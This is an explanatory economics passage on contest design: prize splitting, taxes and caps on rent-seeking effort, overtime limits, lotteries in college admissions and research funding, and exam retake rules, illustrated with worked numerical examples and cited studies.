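Splitting a grant of 100 into two grants of 50, each with its own Tullock contest between the same two teams, doesn't reduce total spending. With r = 1, the teams together spend 25 on each grant, for a total of 50, the same as they would spend on the single grant. Splitting the prize does affect spending when a single contest has a first and a second prize.

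The statistician Francis Galton asked in 1902 how to divide £100 between first and second place, and suggested a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2001), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, point out that he never said what the organiser wanted, and answer the question for an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible. In their model, each competitor knows only their own ability, and prizes go in order of effort. A single prize is best if each unit of effort costs the same as the last or less, but several prizes may be better if each unit costs more than the last.

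In one of their examples, three competitors have a constant cost per unit of effort, equally likely to be anything from 0.5 for the ablest to 1 for the least able. With 100 in prize money, their formulas give:

| | One prize of 100 | Two prizes of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the ablest type (unit cost 0.5) | 154.5 | 61.4 |
| Effort of a middling type (unit cost 0.75) | 30.1 | 42.5 |
| Effort of a weak type (unit cost 0.9) | 4.3 | 18.9 |
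| Average total effort | 136.4 | 115.9 |
| Average total cost | 84.1 | 79.0 |

With two equal prizes, the most able people can relax because coming second is as good as coming first. The others try harder because they now have a realistic chance. Total effort falls by 15%, but its cost falls by only 6%, since more of the effort comes from people who find it hard.

An organiser who wants effort should therefore offer one prize here. Moldovanu and Sela note that an organiser who wants to minimise effort, perhaps because it is wasteful lobbying, should offer two equal prizes.

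The two aims conflict less when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If cost rises with the square of effort, the total costs in the table stay the same, but total effort is highest when the prize is split about 63 to 37. Compared with a single prize, this split raises total effort by about 4% and lowers its cost from 84 to 80. Moldovanu and Sela jokingly apply this to a contest run by the economist Avinash Dixit, who offers 20 dollars to the student who claps longest at the end of his course. They recommend several prizes because clapping soon becomes very painful.

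If competitors know they are equal, splitting the prize reduces their total spending only if the last-placed one gets something. In an all-pay auction, three equal competitors spend the full 100 whether it comes as one prize or as two prizes of 60 and 40. If the prizes are 50, 30 and 20, everyone is sure of at least 20, so they compete only for the remaining 40 and spend 40 in total.

Splitting the prize makes the most able competitors worse off. With the constant costs in the table, the most able type's expected gain falls from 22.7 to 19.3, while the middle type's rises from 2.4 to 5.7. An organiser who needs one outstanding entry may also lose. To tell whether a split has reduced waste, the organiser must add up everyone's effort, including that of any new entrants, because the leaders will reduce their effort even when the total cost hardly changes.

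### A tax on effort

Two people competing for a prize of 100 with r = 1 spend 25 each. If the government taxes effort at 100%, each unit costs them 2 instead of 1, so each puts in 12.5 units and pays 12.5 in tax. Their combined real effort falls from 50 to 25 and the government collects 25, but the competitors still pay 50 between them and have the same chances of winning. Corchón's formula implies that equal competitors' total cost never depends on the cost of a unit of effort. A 300% tax would cut real effort to 12.5 and raise 37.5.

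A tax on effort reduces waste because someone else can use the money. The people who lose from it are those who sell effort to the competitors, such as lobbyists and private tutors. Making an exam harder also means that each mark takes more work, but nobody else can use that extra work.

In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) study when a tax on lobbying or on the winner's profit can raise money without making the firms worse off. Suppose the government takes half of the profit from a licence worth 100, and firms can't deduct their lobbying costs. Two equal firms in an all-pay auction then spend 50 together on average instead of 100, and each expects no profit with or without the tax. In a Tullock contest with r = 1, the same tax halves each firm's expected gain, from 25 to 12.5. If firms could deduct all their lobbying, even when they lost, the tax would reduce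 the prize and the cost of effort equally, and they would lobby as much as before.

When effort is a signal, taxing it can hurt more productive workers. In Spence's example, a unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5. A tax of 1 per unit raises these costs to 2 and 1.5. Half a unit, instead of a full unit, is now enough to deter the less productive worker from imitating the more productive one, so the more productive worker's studying costs 0.25 instead of 0.5. But this worker also pays 0.5 in tax, and is 0.25 worse off overall. The tax per unit is the same for both types, so it narrows the more productive worker's relative cost advantage.

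All these taxes depend on the government being able to see what competitors do. Suppose the two competitors for the prize of 100 can switch to an untaxed form of lobbying that is equally effective but costs 1.5 times as much as the taxed kind does before tax. With a 100% tax, they will both switch. They still pay 50 in total, but all of it is now real cost and the government collects nothing. The highest tax they will pay without switching is 50%, which cuts real effort to 33.3 and raises 16.7. A government that taxed tutoring could have a similar problem, because parents might teach their children themselves and the government couldn't count the hours. If declared effort collapses and the tax raises very little, competitors have probably switched.

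Often the government can see a person's income but not how much of it comes from rent seeking. The usual corrective tax equals the harm an activity does to others. *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* finds that the best correction is smaller than this when rent seekers mainly harm each other, and larger when they mainly reduce the returns to ordinary work. In the first case, a tax can lose some of its effect because when some rent seekers cut back, rent seeking pays better for everyone else.

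Heijdra and Heijnen show that taxing non-labour income and sharing out the revenue can benefit everyone. In the earlier example based on their model, 20 of 100 equally able people gave up work to compete for monopoly profits, and everyone had an income of 1. If the government takes half of those profits and divides the money equally, only about 11 people compete and everyone gets about 1.11, which is a Pareto improvement. If people differ in their talent for rent seeking, the most talented may lose.

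### Caps on spending

Che and Gale show that a cap on each competitor's spending can raise total spending. Take again the licence worth 100 to firm A and 50 to firm B, which goes to the higher spender. Without a cap, A can afford to outspend B. If neither may spend more than 24, A loses this advantage. B can match A by spending 24 and get an even chance of winning, which is worth 25 to B, so both firms spend the maximum.

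| Cap | Total spending | A wins | A's expected gain | B's expected gain | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 26 | 1 | 73 |
| 15 | 30 | 50% | 35 | 10 | 55 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 15 | 45 |

The last column treats all spending as waste and adds the 50 lost whenever the licence goes to B. Any cap between 18.75 and 25 raises spending, but only a cap below 12.5 reduces the total loss. If A valued the licence more than three times as much as B did, even a complete ban on spending would increase the loss, because the licence would go to B too often.

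Every cap in the table hurts A and helps B. That may be desirable if B is a consumer group whose members each leave the lobbying to the others. As Che and Gale point out, such a group spends less than its members' real stake would justify, so improving its chances can raise total surplus.

A tighter cap can also bring in new competitors. Suppose a third firm, C, values the licence at 40. It stays out if there is no cap or if the cap is 14, in which case A and B spend a total of 28. At a cap of 13, a one-in-three chance of winning is worth about 13.3 to C, slightly more than it has to spend, so all three firms spend 13 and the total rises to 39. *Political Contribution Caps and Lobby Formation* reaches a similar conclusion from a bargaining model. A moderate cap strengthens lobbies' bargaining position with the politician, so more of them form, and the paper reports consistent evidence from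 US states.

But caps don't always backfire. Two firms that both value the licence at 100 would spend a total of 48 under a cap of 24, compared with 100 without one. Caps can also reduce spending when luck affects who wins. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and valuations of 100 and 50, a cap of 15 lowers total spending from 33.3 to 27.4, because B responds to A's lower spending by spending only slightly more. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) finds that if the politician favours one side's policy, tightening a cap that already binds always reduces expected contributions.

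Real spending on US congressional campaigns doubled between 1976 and 1992, while contribution limits were in force. Che and Gale consider this consistent with their model but not conclusive. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that few contributions come close to the limits, which makes the increase weak evidence for the model.

Competitors can also break or avoid a cap. *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment* (Kaplan and Wettstein, 2006) mentions an Israeli party that paid a $3.2 million fine for breaking campaign finance rules, and the University of Oregon, which obeyed strict limits on recruiting athletes but spent $3 million on a football locker room. The paper shows that if firms can exceed a cap at an extra cost, the cap lowers their bids but not their total expected costs, including fines and the cost of evasion. A and B would still pay a total of 37.5 on average, and A would still win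 three times in four.

In their reply, Che and Gale trace the disagreement to how rigid the cap is. Their result applies if spending one dollar too much means disqualification, while Kaplan and Wettstein's applies if it means a small fine. A regulator can often tell how a cap has failed. Under a rigid cap that is too high, formerly passive rivals start spending the maximum, whereas under a cap that contestants can get around, official spending falls while fines and gifts in kind increase.

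### A speed limit in the rat race

In the production line example with hidden types, a low type working at speed s produced 1 + s at an effort cost of s²/2, and a high type produced 3 + s at an effort cost of s²/4. In the rat race, low types worked at speed 1 and ended up with 1.5 after subtracting effort costs, while high types worked at speed 3 and ended up with 3.75.

Suppose the law limits the speed to 2. High types can no longer work fast enough to separate themselves, so everyone takes the pooled job at speed 2. If a share p of workers are high types, each high type keeps 2 + 2p, and each low type keeps 1 less because the same speed is harder for them.

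| Share of high types | High type keeps | Low type keeps | Average surplus with the cap | Average surplus in the rat race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.50 | 2.63 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.85 | 3.64 |

The cap saves 0.25 for each high type, who no longer works too fast, but wastes 0.5 for each low type, who now works at speed 2 instead of the more suitable speed 1. Total surplus therefore rises only if more than two-thirds of workers are high types. High types also have to share their output with low types, so they gain only if they make up more than seven-eighths of the workforce. If their share is between two-thirds and seven-eighths, the cap raises total surplus but leaves high types worse off, even though it is meant to help them.

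Pooling can last this time because the cap bans the slightly faster work that a rival firm would otherwise offer to high types. But if high types already subsidise low types' pay, as in Miyazaki's arrangement, there is less waste to remove. With 90% high types, the cap would lower average surplus from 3.74 to 3.70.

Willington and Navarro (2015) are more pessimistic. In their model, workers also have to search for jobs, and a maximum-hours rule reduces both hours and unemployment. But wages fall and too many firms enter the market, which leaves the affected workers and society worse off.

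### Legal limits on working hours

A legal limit on working hours makes everyone cut back together, which could help people like the associates in Landers and colleagues' survey, who were reluctant to cut back alone. The European Union set a weekly limit of 48 hours in 1993, and South Korea lowered its limit from 68 to 52 in 2018. In 2019 Japan capped overtime at 360 hours a year, which amounts to a working week of about 47 hours, although firms can exceed the cap under special agreements.

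Burdin, Kambayashi and Kato (2026), in *The Impact of Overtime Limits on Firms and Workers*, treat the Japanese reform as a possible remedy for a rat race. They compared workplaces that were more and less exposed to the cap, before and after it took effect. At the more exposed workplaces, monthly overtime fell by 5 hours per worker, or 25%, while total hours fell by about 2%. Pay fell by 1.4% and employment did not change. Women gained better access to career-track jobs, which we would expect if firms had been using extreme overtime to select people for those jobs. In the production-line example, the people the cap lets in are also less productive. But if many capable people avoid long hours because they have children to look after, the other workers lose less by sharing a pay scale with them.

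Burdin and colleagues also found signs of evasion. Among workers who had exceeded the limit, paid overtime fell by 3.6 hours a week, but men added about one hour of unpaid overtime. Women's life satisfaction rose by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, while men's did not improve. This suggests that some men were still trying to impress their employers by working extra hours unpaid.

*Can Capping Overtime Improve Worker Welfare?* (Kawaguchi and Ogawa, 2026) follows individual workers from 2015 to 2023. Those who had worked more than 47 hours a week reported better health and less conflict between work and home, and their annual pay fell only slightly. Firms seem to have reduced tasks instead of making people work faster. Overall life satisfaction improved little, and some workers took second jobs, so people who wanted the overtime pay may be worse off.

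Both studies cover hours, pay and well-being, but we would also need the value of the lost output to tell whether total surplus rose. The small fall in pay suggests that the last hours worked produced little, although firms may have been slow to adjust salaries.

Carcillo, Hijzen and colleagues (2023) conclude that South Korea's lower limit on working hours can weaken the country's long-hours culture but can't end it on its own. Kawaguchi and Ogawa cite two studies of the reform in which workers on non-regular contracts made up for the hours that regular employees no longer worked.

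Japan has since loosened its enforcement. According to News On Japan's *Japan's Revised Labor Guidelines Focus on Workers' Health*, the legal limits remain, but from 1 September 2026 inspectors no longer press all workplaces to keep overtime within 45 hours a month and instead check whether employers protect their staff's health. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan to relax overtime regulation under workaholic PM* reports that about 40% of businesses have agreements allowing up to 100 hours of overtime a month, and that the change partly reflects employers' complaints about labour shortages. If shortages are the main cause of long hours, overtime should now rise mostly in understaffed firms, but if a rat race also contributes, overtime should rise among young career-track employees even in firms with enough staff.

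## Using coarser rankings and partial lotteries

An organiser can also rank people less precisely, without changing the prizes or how burdensome effort is. An exam board might report only that a candidate came in the lowest 60%, and share out that group's places by lottery. People who expect to end up in the group then have no reason to outdo each other. Some of them will get a worse place on average than they would have won, but they are still better off if the effort they save is worth more to them than the difference.

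### Exam places with and without a ranking

*Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2026) shows when this helps every applicant. In the model, many students compete for many college places, and all agree on which places are better. Each place has a value y between 0 and 1, and each student has a type x between 0 and 1. A student who gets a place of value y at effort cost c receives a payoff of xy − c. The same students gain and lose if ability lowers the cost of effort instead, so that the payoff is y − c/x.

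With so many competitors, each student can predict almost exactly which place a given score will win. In equilibrium, more able students score higher, so the student at the 70th percentile of ability gets the place at the 70th percentile of quality.

A slightly abler student could always copy the score of the student just below and would value the same place slightly more. A student's payoff therefore rises with type at a rate equal to the value of the place, starting from 0 for the lowest type:

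U(x) = ∫₀ˣ y(t) dt.

Suppose the values of the places are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let F(x) be the share of students whose type is below x. Type x then gets a place worth F(x). If F(x) = x², so that strong students are common, the contest gives type x a payoff of x³/3. A free lottery for all the places gives everyone a place worth 1/2 on average, and type x a payoff of x/2.

| Type | Value of the place won | Effort cost | Payoff from the contest | Payoff from the lottery |
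|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.341 | 0.171 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.50 |

Even the most able student prefers the lottery. The contest guarantees this student the best place, but the effort of staying ahead of so many strong rivals uses up two-thirds of that place's value.

If F(x) = √x instead, strong students are rare. The top type then spends only 1/3 to get the best place and keeps 2/3, compared with 1/2 from the lottery. The quarter of students with types above 9/16 are worse off under the lottery.

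When places are spread evenly, the top type's payoff from the contest is 1 minus the average type. The lottery therefore leaves nobody worse off if the average type is at least 1/2. This condition holds in the first example, where the average is 2/3, but not in the second, where it is 1/3.

In the second example, the average payoff is 1/6 with both the lottery and the contest. But if ability makes effort easier instead of making a place more valuable, the average is 1/2 with the lottery and 1/3 with the contest. Each student prefers the same system in both versions, so asking who gains is safer than comparing averages.

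### Which ranks to pool

A lottery for everyone is only the most extreme way of pooling. Suppose the exam board pools all students between types x₁ and x₂, who then share their usual places at random. Krishna and colleagues show that nobody loses if the average place in the pool is worth at least

(1/(x₂ − x₁)) · ∫ y(t) dt, taken from x₁ to x₂.

The ablest person in the pool gives up the best place, so if that person doesn't lose, nobody else does. With evenly spread places, nobody loses if and only if the average type in the pool is at or above the midpoint between x₁ and x₂.

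For example, suppose 20% of students have types between 0 and 0.1, 60% between 0.1 and 0.2, and 20% between 0.2 and 1, spread evenly within each range. The average type is 0.22, and a lottery for everyone would cut the top student's payoff from 0.78 to 0.50. But the average type in the lowest 80% is 0.125, which is above 0.1, the midpoint of that group's range, so pooling the group hurts nobody.

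The ablest student in this pool has type 0.2. In the contest, this student would have put in effort worth 0.10 to win a place worth 0.16 to them, for a net gain of 0.06. In the pool, the student makes no effort and gets a place worth 0.08 on average. Students above the pool keep the same places and also gain 0.02, because the pool is now more attractive and they need less effort to deter its members from competing with them.

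An exam board may not know how much students value different places. Pooling places still hurts no one if, at every ability level in the pool's range, the share of members below that level is no larger than it would be if abilities were spread evenly across the range. In the example, only a quarter of the pool is in the lower half of its range. But when students become steadily rarer as ability rises, as with F(x) = √x, pooling unequal places always hurts someone.

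All these gains are expected before the draw. Afterwards, a student from the top of the pool who draws the worst place may well wish the exam board had ranked everyone.

### The Turkish estimate

Krishna and colleagues apply the model to Turkish university admissions, where students can retake the entrance exam every year. They infer the value of a better score from students' decisions to retake the exam. Some students with nearly perfect scores try again, so the best places must be worth much more than those just below them. They infer the cost of effort from students' choices between public, private and selective schools, with or without preparatory courses. They then find the distribution of ability that would make the observed scores the students' best choices.

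About 52% of students fall in the lowest 9% of the estimated ability scale. Pooling them would hurt nobody, however much students value the different places. It would also benefit those above the pool, so the pool can grow to about 63% of students before that benefit runs out.

With the larger pool, estimated utility rises by about 32% on average and by 83% among pooled students. Students above the pool neither gain nor lose. The more able students in the pool get worse places on average, but nobody in the pool has to pay for test preparation anymore.

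These figures come from a simulation, and nobody has tried the policy on these students. The basic model assumes that students choose their scores exactly, but pooling still raised students' utility, whatever their starting position, when the researchers simulated luck, retakes and several kinds of ability. A harder problem is that the model assumes students agree about which colleges are best, when in fact they disagree.

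### The laboratory test

The researchers also tested the policy on 602 people in a laboratory. Each person had an ability level and chose how much to spend on "virtual study materials" to reach fixed admission thresholds. They did this once with a full ranking and once with the lowest group pooled. Pooling raised total payoffs by 18.9%, close to the predicted 20%. Payoffs for people with low ability rose by over 70%, compared with a prediction of about 65%.

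People with higher ability should have been unaffected, but their payoffs fell by 1.7%. The loss came from people with an ability of 0.12, the lowest level above the pool. Some of them spent nothing and took the lottery, although they could have earned more by studying for a better place. Krishna and colleagues think these people may have liked leaving the choice to chance, as some students do in real school applications. For Turkish students, the results suggest that at least 85% would be no worse off and up to 15% might lose slightly.

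The thresholds were fixed, so participants didn't compete with each other. The experiment shows that people understand the choice between studying and a lottery, but it couldn't test whether rivals just above the pool would overspend, as people do in most laboratory contests.

### Proposals written only to be ranked

Research grants have a similar problem. Academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time preparing grant proposals, according to one survey. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, model a funder that wants the best projects and has no other use for the proposals.

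In the model, it is easier to write a strong proposal for a good project. Writing sharpens a researcher's ideas, so part of the effort is useful, and the rest is waste. If reviewers rank proposals perfectly, everyone whose project is above the funding cutoff writes an equally strong proposal, and nobody else applies. The proposals must be strong enough to deter researchers just below the cutoff from applying, so for a researcher exactly at the cutoff, the waste equals the value of the grant.

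The table uses the paper's illustrative example, in which project values range from 0.25 to 1 and good projects are rare. In the last column, winning a grant also brings the researcher a private reward worth 0.25, such as prestige or a better chance of promotion.

| Funding rule | Average value of a funded project | Waste per grant | Gain to science | Gain with the private reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
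| Fund the best 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Fund the best 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Fund the best 5% | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Best 45% enter a draw that funds 15% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

As the funding rate falls, the funded projects get better but the waste grows faster. When winners also receive the private reward, a funder that supports only the best 15% does more harm than good, because researchers compete partly for something that has no value to science. Even without the private reward, if reviewers rank proposals perfectly, the net gain disappears as the number of grants falls to one. Reviewers' mistakes limit the waste, because top researchers then gain little from polishing a proposal further.

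In the draw, one qualifier in three gets a grant, so qualifying is worth a third as much as a certain grant. Each researcher spends a third of what they would spend if the funder supported all of the best 45%. The waste per grant is the same as in the first row because the number of grants is also a third as large. With the draw, this waste depends on the share of researchers who qualify, not on the number of grants.

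Making proposals shorter or more useful doesn't reduce waste in this model. If more of the work that goes into a proposal has value of its own, researchers do more work until they waste as much as before. Gross and Bergstrom mention two reforms that fit this prediction. When two divisions of the US National Science Foundation replaced two competitions a year with a single two-stage one, applicants' total workload hardly fell. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of its applications, researchers spent more time on them.

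The case for the draw is weaker if society gains more from a project than the researcher does, because the researcher's gain determines how much effort goes into the proposal, while society's gain determines how much it matters to choose well. With the numbers in the table and no private reward, funding the best 15% is better than the draw if a project is worth more than about 1.7 times as much to society as to the researcher. A funder could compromise by giving the best proposals a higher chance in the draw, which would put both the waste and the average quality between those of the two options.

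### Funders that have tried lotteries

*Research Funding* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) had already proposed a draw among good proposals, mainly because reviewers can't rank them reliably and may be biased. More than a dozen funders have now used or tested some form of lottery, according to *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese report on a *Nature* feature. Since 2022, the Swiss National Science Foundation has drawn lots when proposals near the funding line are too close to separate. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a draw since 2013 for exploratory grants of NZ$150,000.

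Since 2022, the British Academy has awarded its small research grants by lottery among all applications that pass a quality check. *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (British Academy, 2025) reports that about 60% pass. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants before the change and 19% after it, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Most of the increase in their share of awards therefore seems to come from their larger share of applicants.

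Annual applications rose from 643 to 1,257, so the total time spent on them fell only if each applicant spent about half as long as before. The published results don't include the hours applicants spent. In an ordinary contest with free entry, adding luck can also attract so many new entrants that total effort doesn't fall.

Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports an analysis in which applications to 12 funders rose by an average of 57% between 2022 and 2025. But in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (2025), Thomas, Barnett and Emond compare the small grants with fellowships that the Academy still awards in the usual way, and estimate that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year.

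A German funder holds its lottery first, and only the winners submit a full proposal for review. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that this procedure costs 68% less than ordinary single-stage review. The number of funded projects led by women rose by 23% compared with the previous procedure. About half of applicants preferred the new system.

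In Gross and Bergstrom's model, drawing lots first saves no more writing time than drawing them last. If a draw picks a third of researchers and the funder then supports the best 45% of them, fewer people write proposals, but each has three times as much reason to write a good one, and the waste per grant is again 0.38. An estimate that assumes people spend as long on each full proposal as before would therefore overstate the writing time saved, though reviewers would still have less to read.

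Some funders are wary of lotteries. 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026) reports the objection that a draw, unlike expert review, can't assess how a project fits with existing methods and questions. Funders may also find it hard to tell taxpayers that luck decides who gets their money.

In September 2026, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, announced eight measures to deal with the flood of applications, none of which is a lottery. Salmon (2026) explains in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that one measure is to limit how many applications each university can submit. This can shift the work to universities, which must then choose between their own researchers. Another is to give fewer, larger grants, which reduces the number of competitions but raises the stakes in each.

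### When a lottery increases effort

A lottery that is hard to qualify for doesn't save effort. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Optimal Large-Contest Design*, shows that an organiser who wants as much effort as possible may choose such a lottery. Suppose there are prizes worth 100 each for a fifth of a large group of identical people, and an effort of e costs e². If the highest efforts always win, a fifth of the people put in an effort of 10, which costs 100, and the others stay out, so average effort is 2. If everyone who reaches an effort of 4.47 enters a draw instead, everyone takes part, at a cost of 20 each for a one-in-five chance of 100. Average effort rises to 4.47.

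Both systems use up the full value of the prizes. A funder that wants to reduce waste should therefore check how much work it takes to qualify, as well as whether the final decision is random.

A step is a level of performance at which the chance of winning jumps. When people are identical and the organiser sees their effort exactly, at least one optimal rule has no more than two steps. With n types of people, an optimal rule may need up to n + 1 steps. The Swiss system has two: weak proposals get nothing, those near the funding line may enter a draw, and the best are certain to get a grant.

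The draw produces the most effort only when performance closely reflects effort. If luck plays a large part, rewarding the best performers produces more. In this model, then, reviewers' inability to tell good proposals apart is a reason against a lottery if the organiser wants more effort. Funders usually cite the same inability in defence of lotteries, which is consistent with the model because they want to save effort and choose fairly.

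### Losses to other people

Krishna and colleagues' condition ensures that no applicant loses, but it ignores effects on other people. In the example with F(x) = x², the lottery lowers the average value of students' places from 0.40 to 0.33, because the most able students no longer get the best ones, but it saves students an average of 0.27 in effort. If better matching benefits other people, such as a doctor's future patients, the lottery could make society worse off. In this example, that would happen only if others gained more than three times as much from each match as the student does.

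Students may also learn something useful from their effort. In the same example, they gain an average of 0.20 from the lottery by giving up effort that cost them 0.27. If each unit spent on preparation brought other people a benefit of more than 0.75, society would be better off keeping the contest. That seems unlikely for practice in exam technique, but more plausible for learning mathematics. The Turkish estimate includes school choice in effort, so pooling the lowest 63% could also weaken the incentive to get a good education.

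### Rival institutions

A national exam board can report less, but a single school that does so may lose its best students to other schools. In *Signaling Design*, Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025) study schools that choose both their fees and how much to tell employers about students' effort. In the model, students learn nothing from their effort, and employers hire only people who have attended a school.

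In Spence's two-group example, half the workers are worth 1 and half are worth 2. A school with no rivals gives everyone the same certificate. Employers pay all graduates 1.5 and nobody makes any effort, so nothing is wasted. But the school charges a fee of 1.5, which takes the whole surplus.

Competing schools cut their fees and attract more productive students by offering certificates that distinguish those students from the rest. In the most robust equilibrium, fees fall to zero, less productive students earn 1, and more productive students earn 2 and spend 0.5 on effort. The average surplus falls from 1.5 to 1.25, but students now keep all of it.

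Both groups of students therefore prefer competition to a monopoly, even though competition brings back the waste. A public exam board that charged nothing could avoid both problems, but only if universities and employers had no other way to compare students with the same grade. If universities set their own tests for these students, the contest would start again in those tests.

Competition can also be more efficient than a monopoly when some workers would do harm in the job. A monopoly school can normally use its fee to keep these workers out, but if students can't borrow enough to pay a high fee, the school may lower it and admit the harmful workers too.

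### Retaking the test

Exam rules can make scores less informative without treating people more equally. In *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026) compare two ways of handling retakes. Under single-sitting rules, a university counts an applicant's best complete test. Under superscoring, it combines the best mathematics score and the best verbal score, even if they come from different days.

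Suppose a student would score 600 in each of two sections on an average day, and luck adds or subtracts 50 points in each with equal probability. The total for one sitting averages 1,200. After two sittings, the higher total averages 1,237.5 and the superscore, which combines the best score from each section, averages 1,250, although the student has learned nothing in between.

Students in the model also prepare less for the first test under superscoring, because they can keep a good result in one section and work only on the other before the retake. Scores can therefore rise while learning falls. Single-sitting scores measure ability more accurately, but they disadvantage able students who can't afford to prepare for both sections at once. A higher cost of retaking makes students prepare more for the first test, but it also keeps poorer students from retaking it.

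The model assumes students care about the score itself, but university applicants mostly need to beat each other. If every applicant takes the test twice and gains 50 points, the cutoff also rises by 50 and nobody gains a place. An applicant who can afford only one sitting is 50 points further from getting in.
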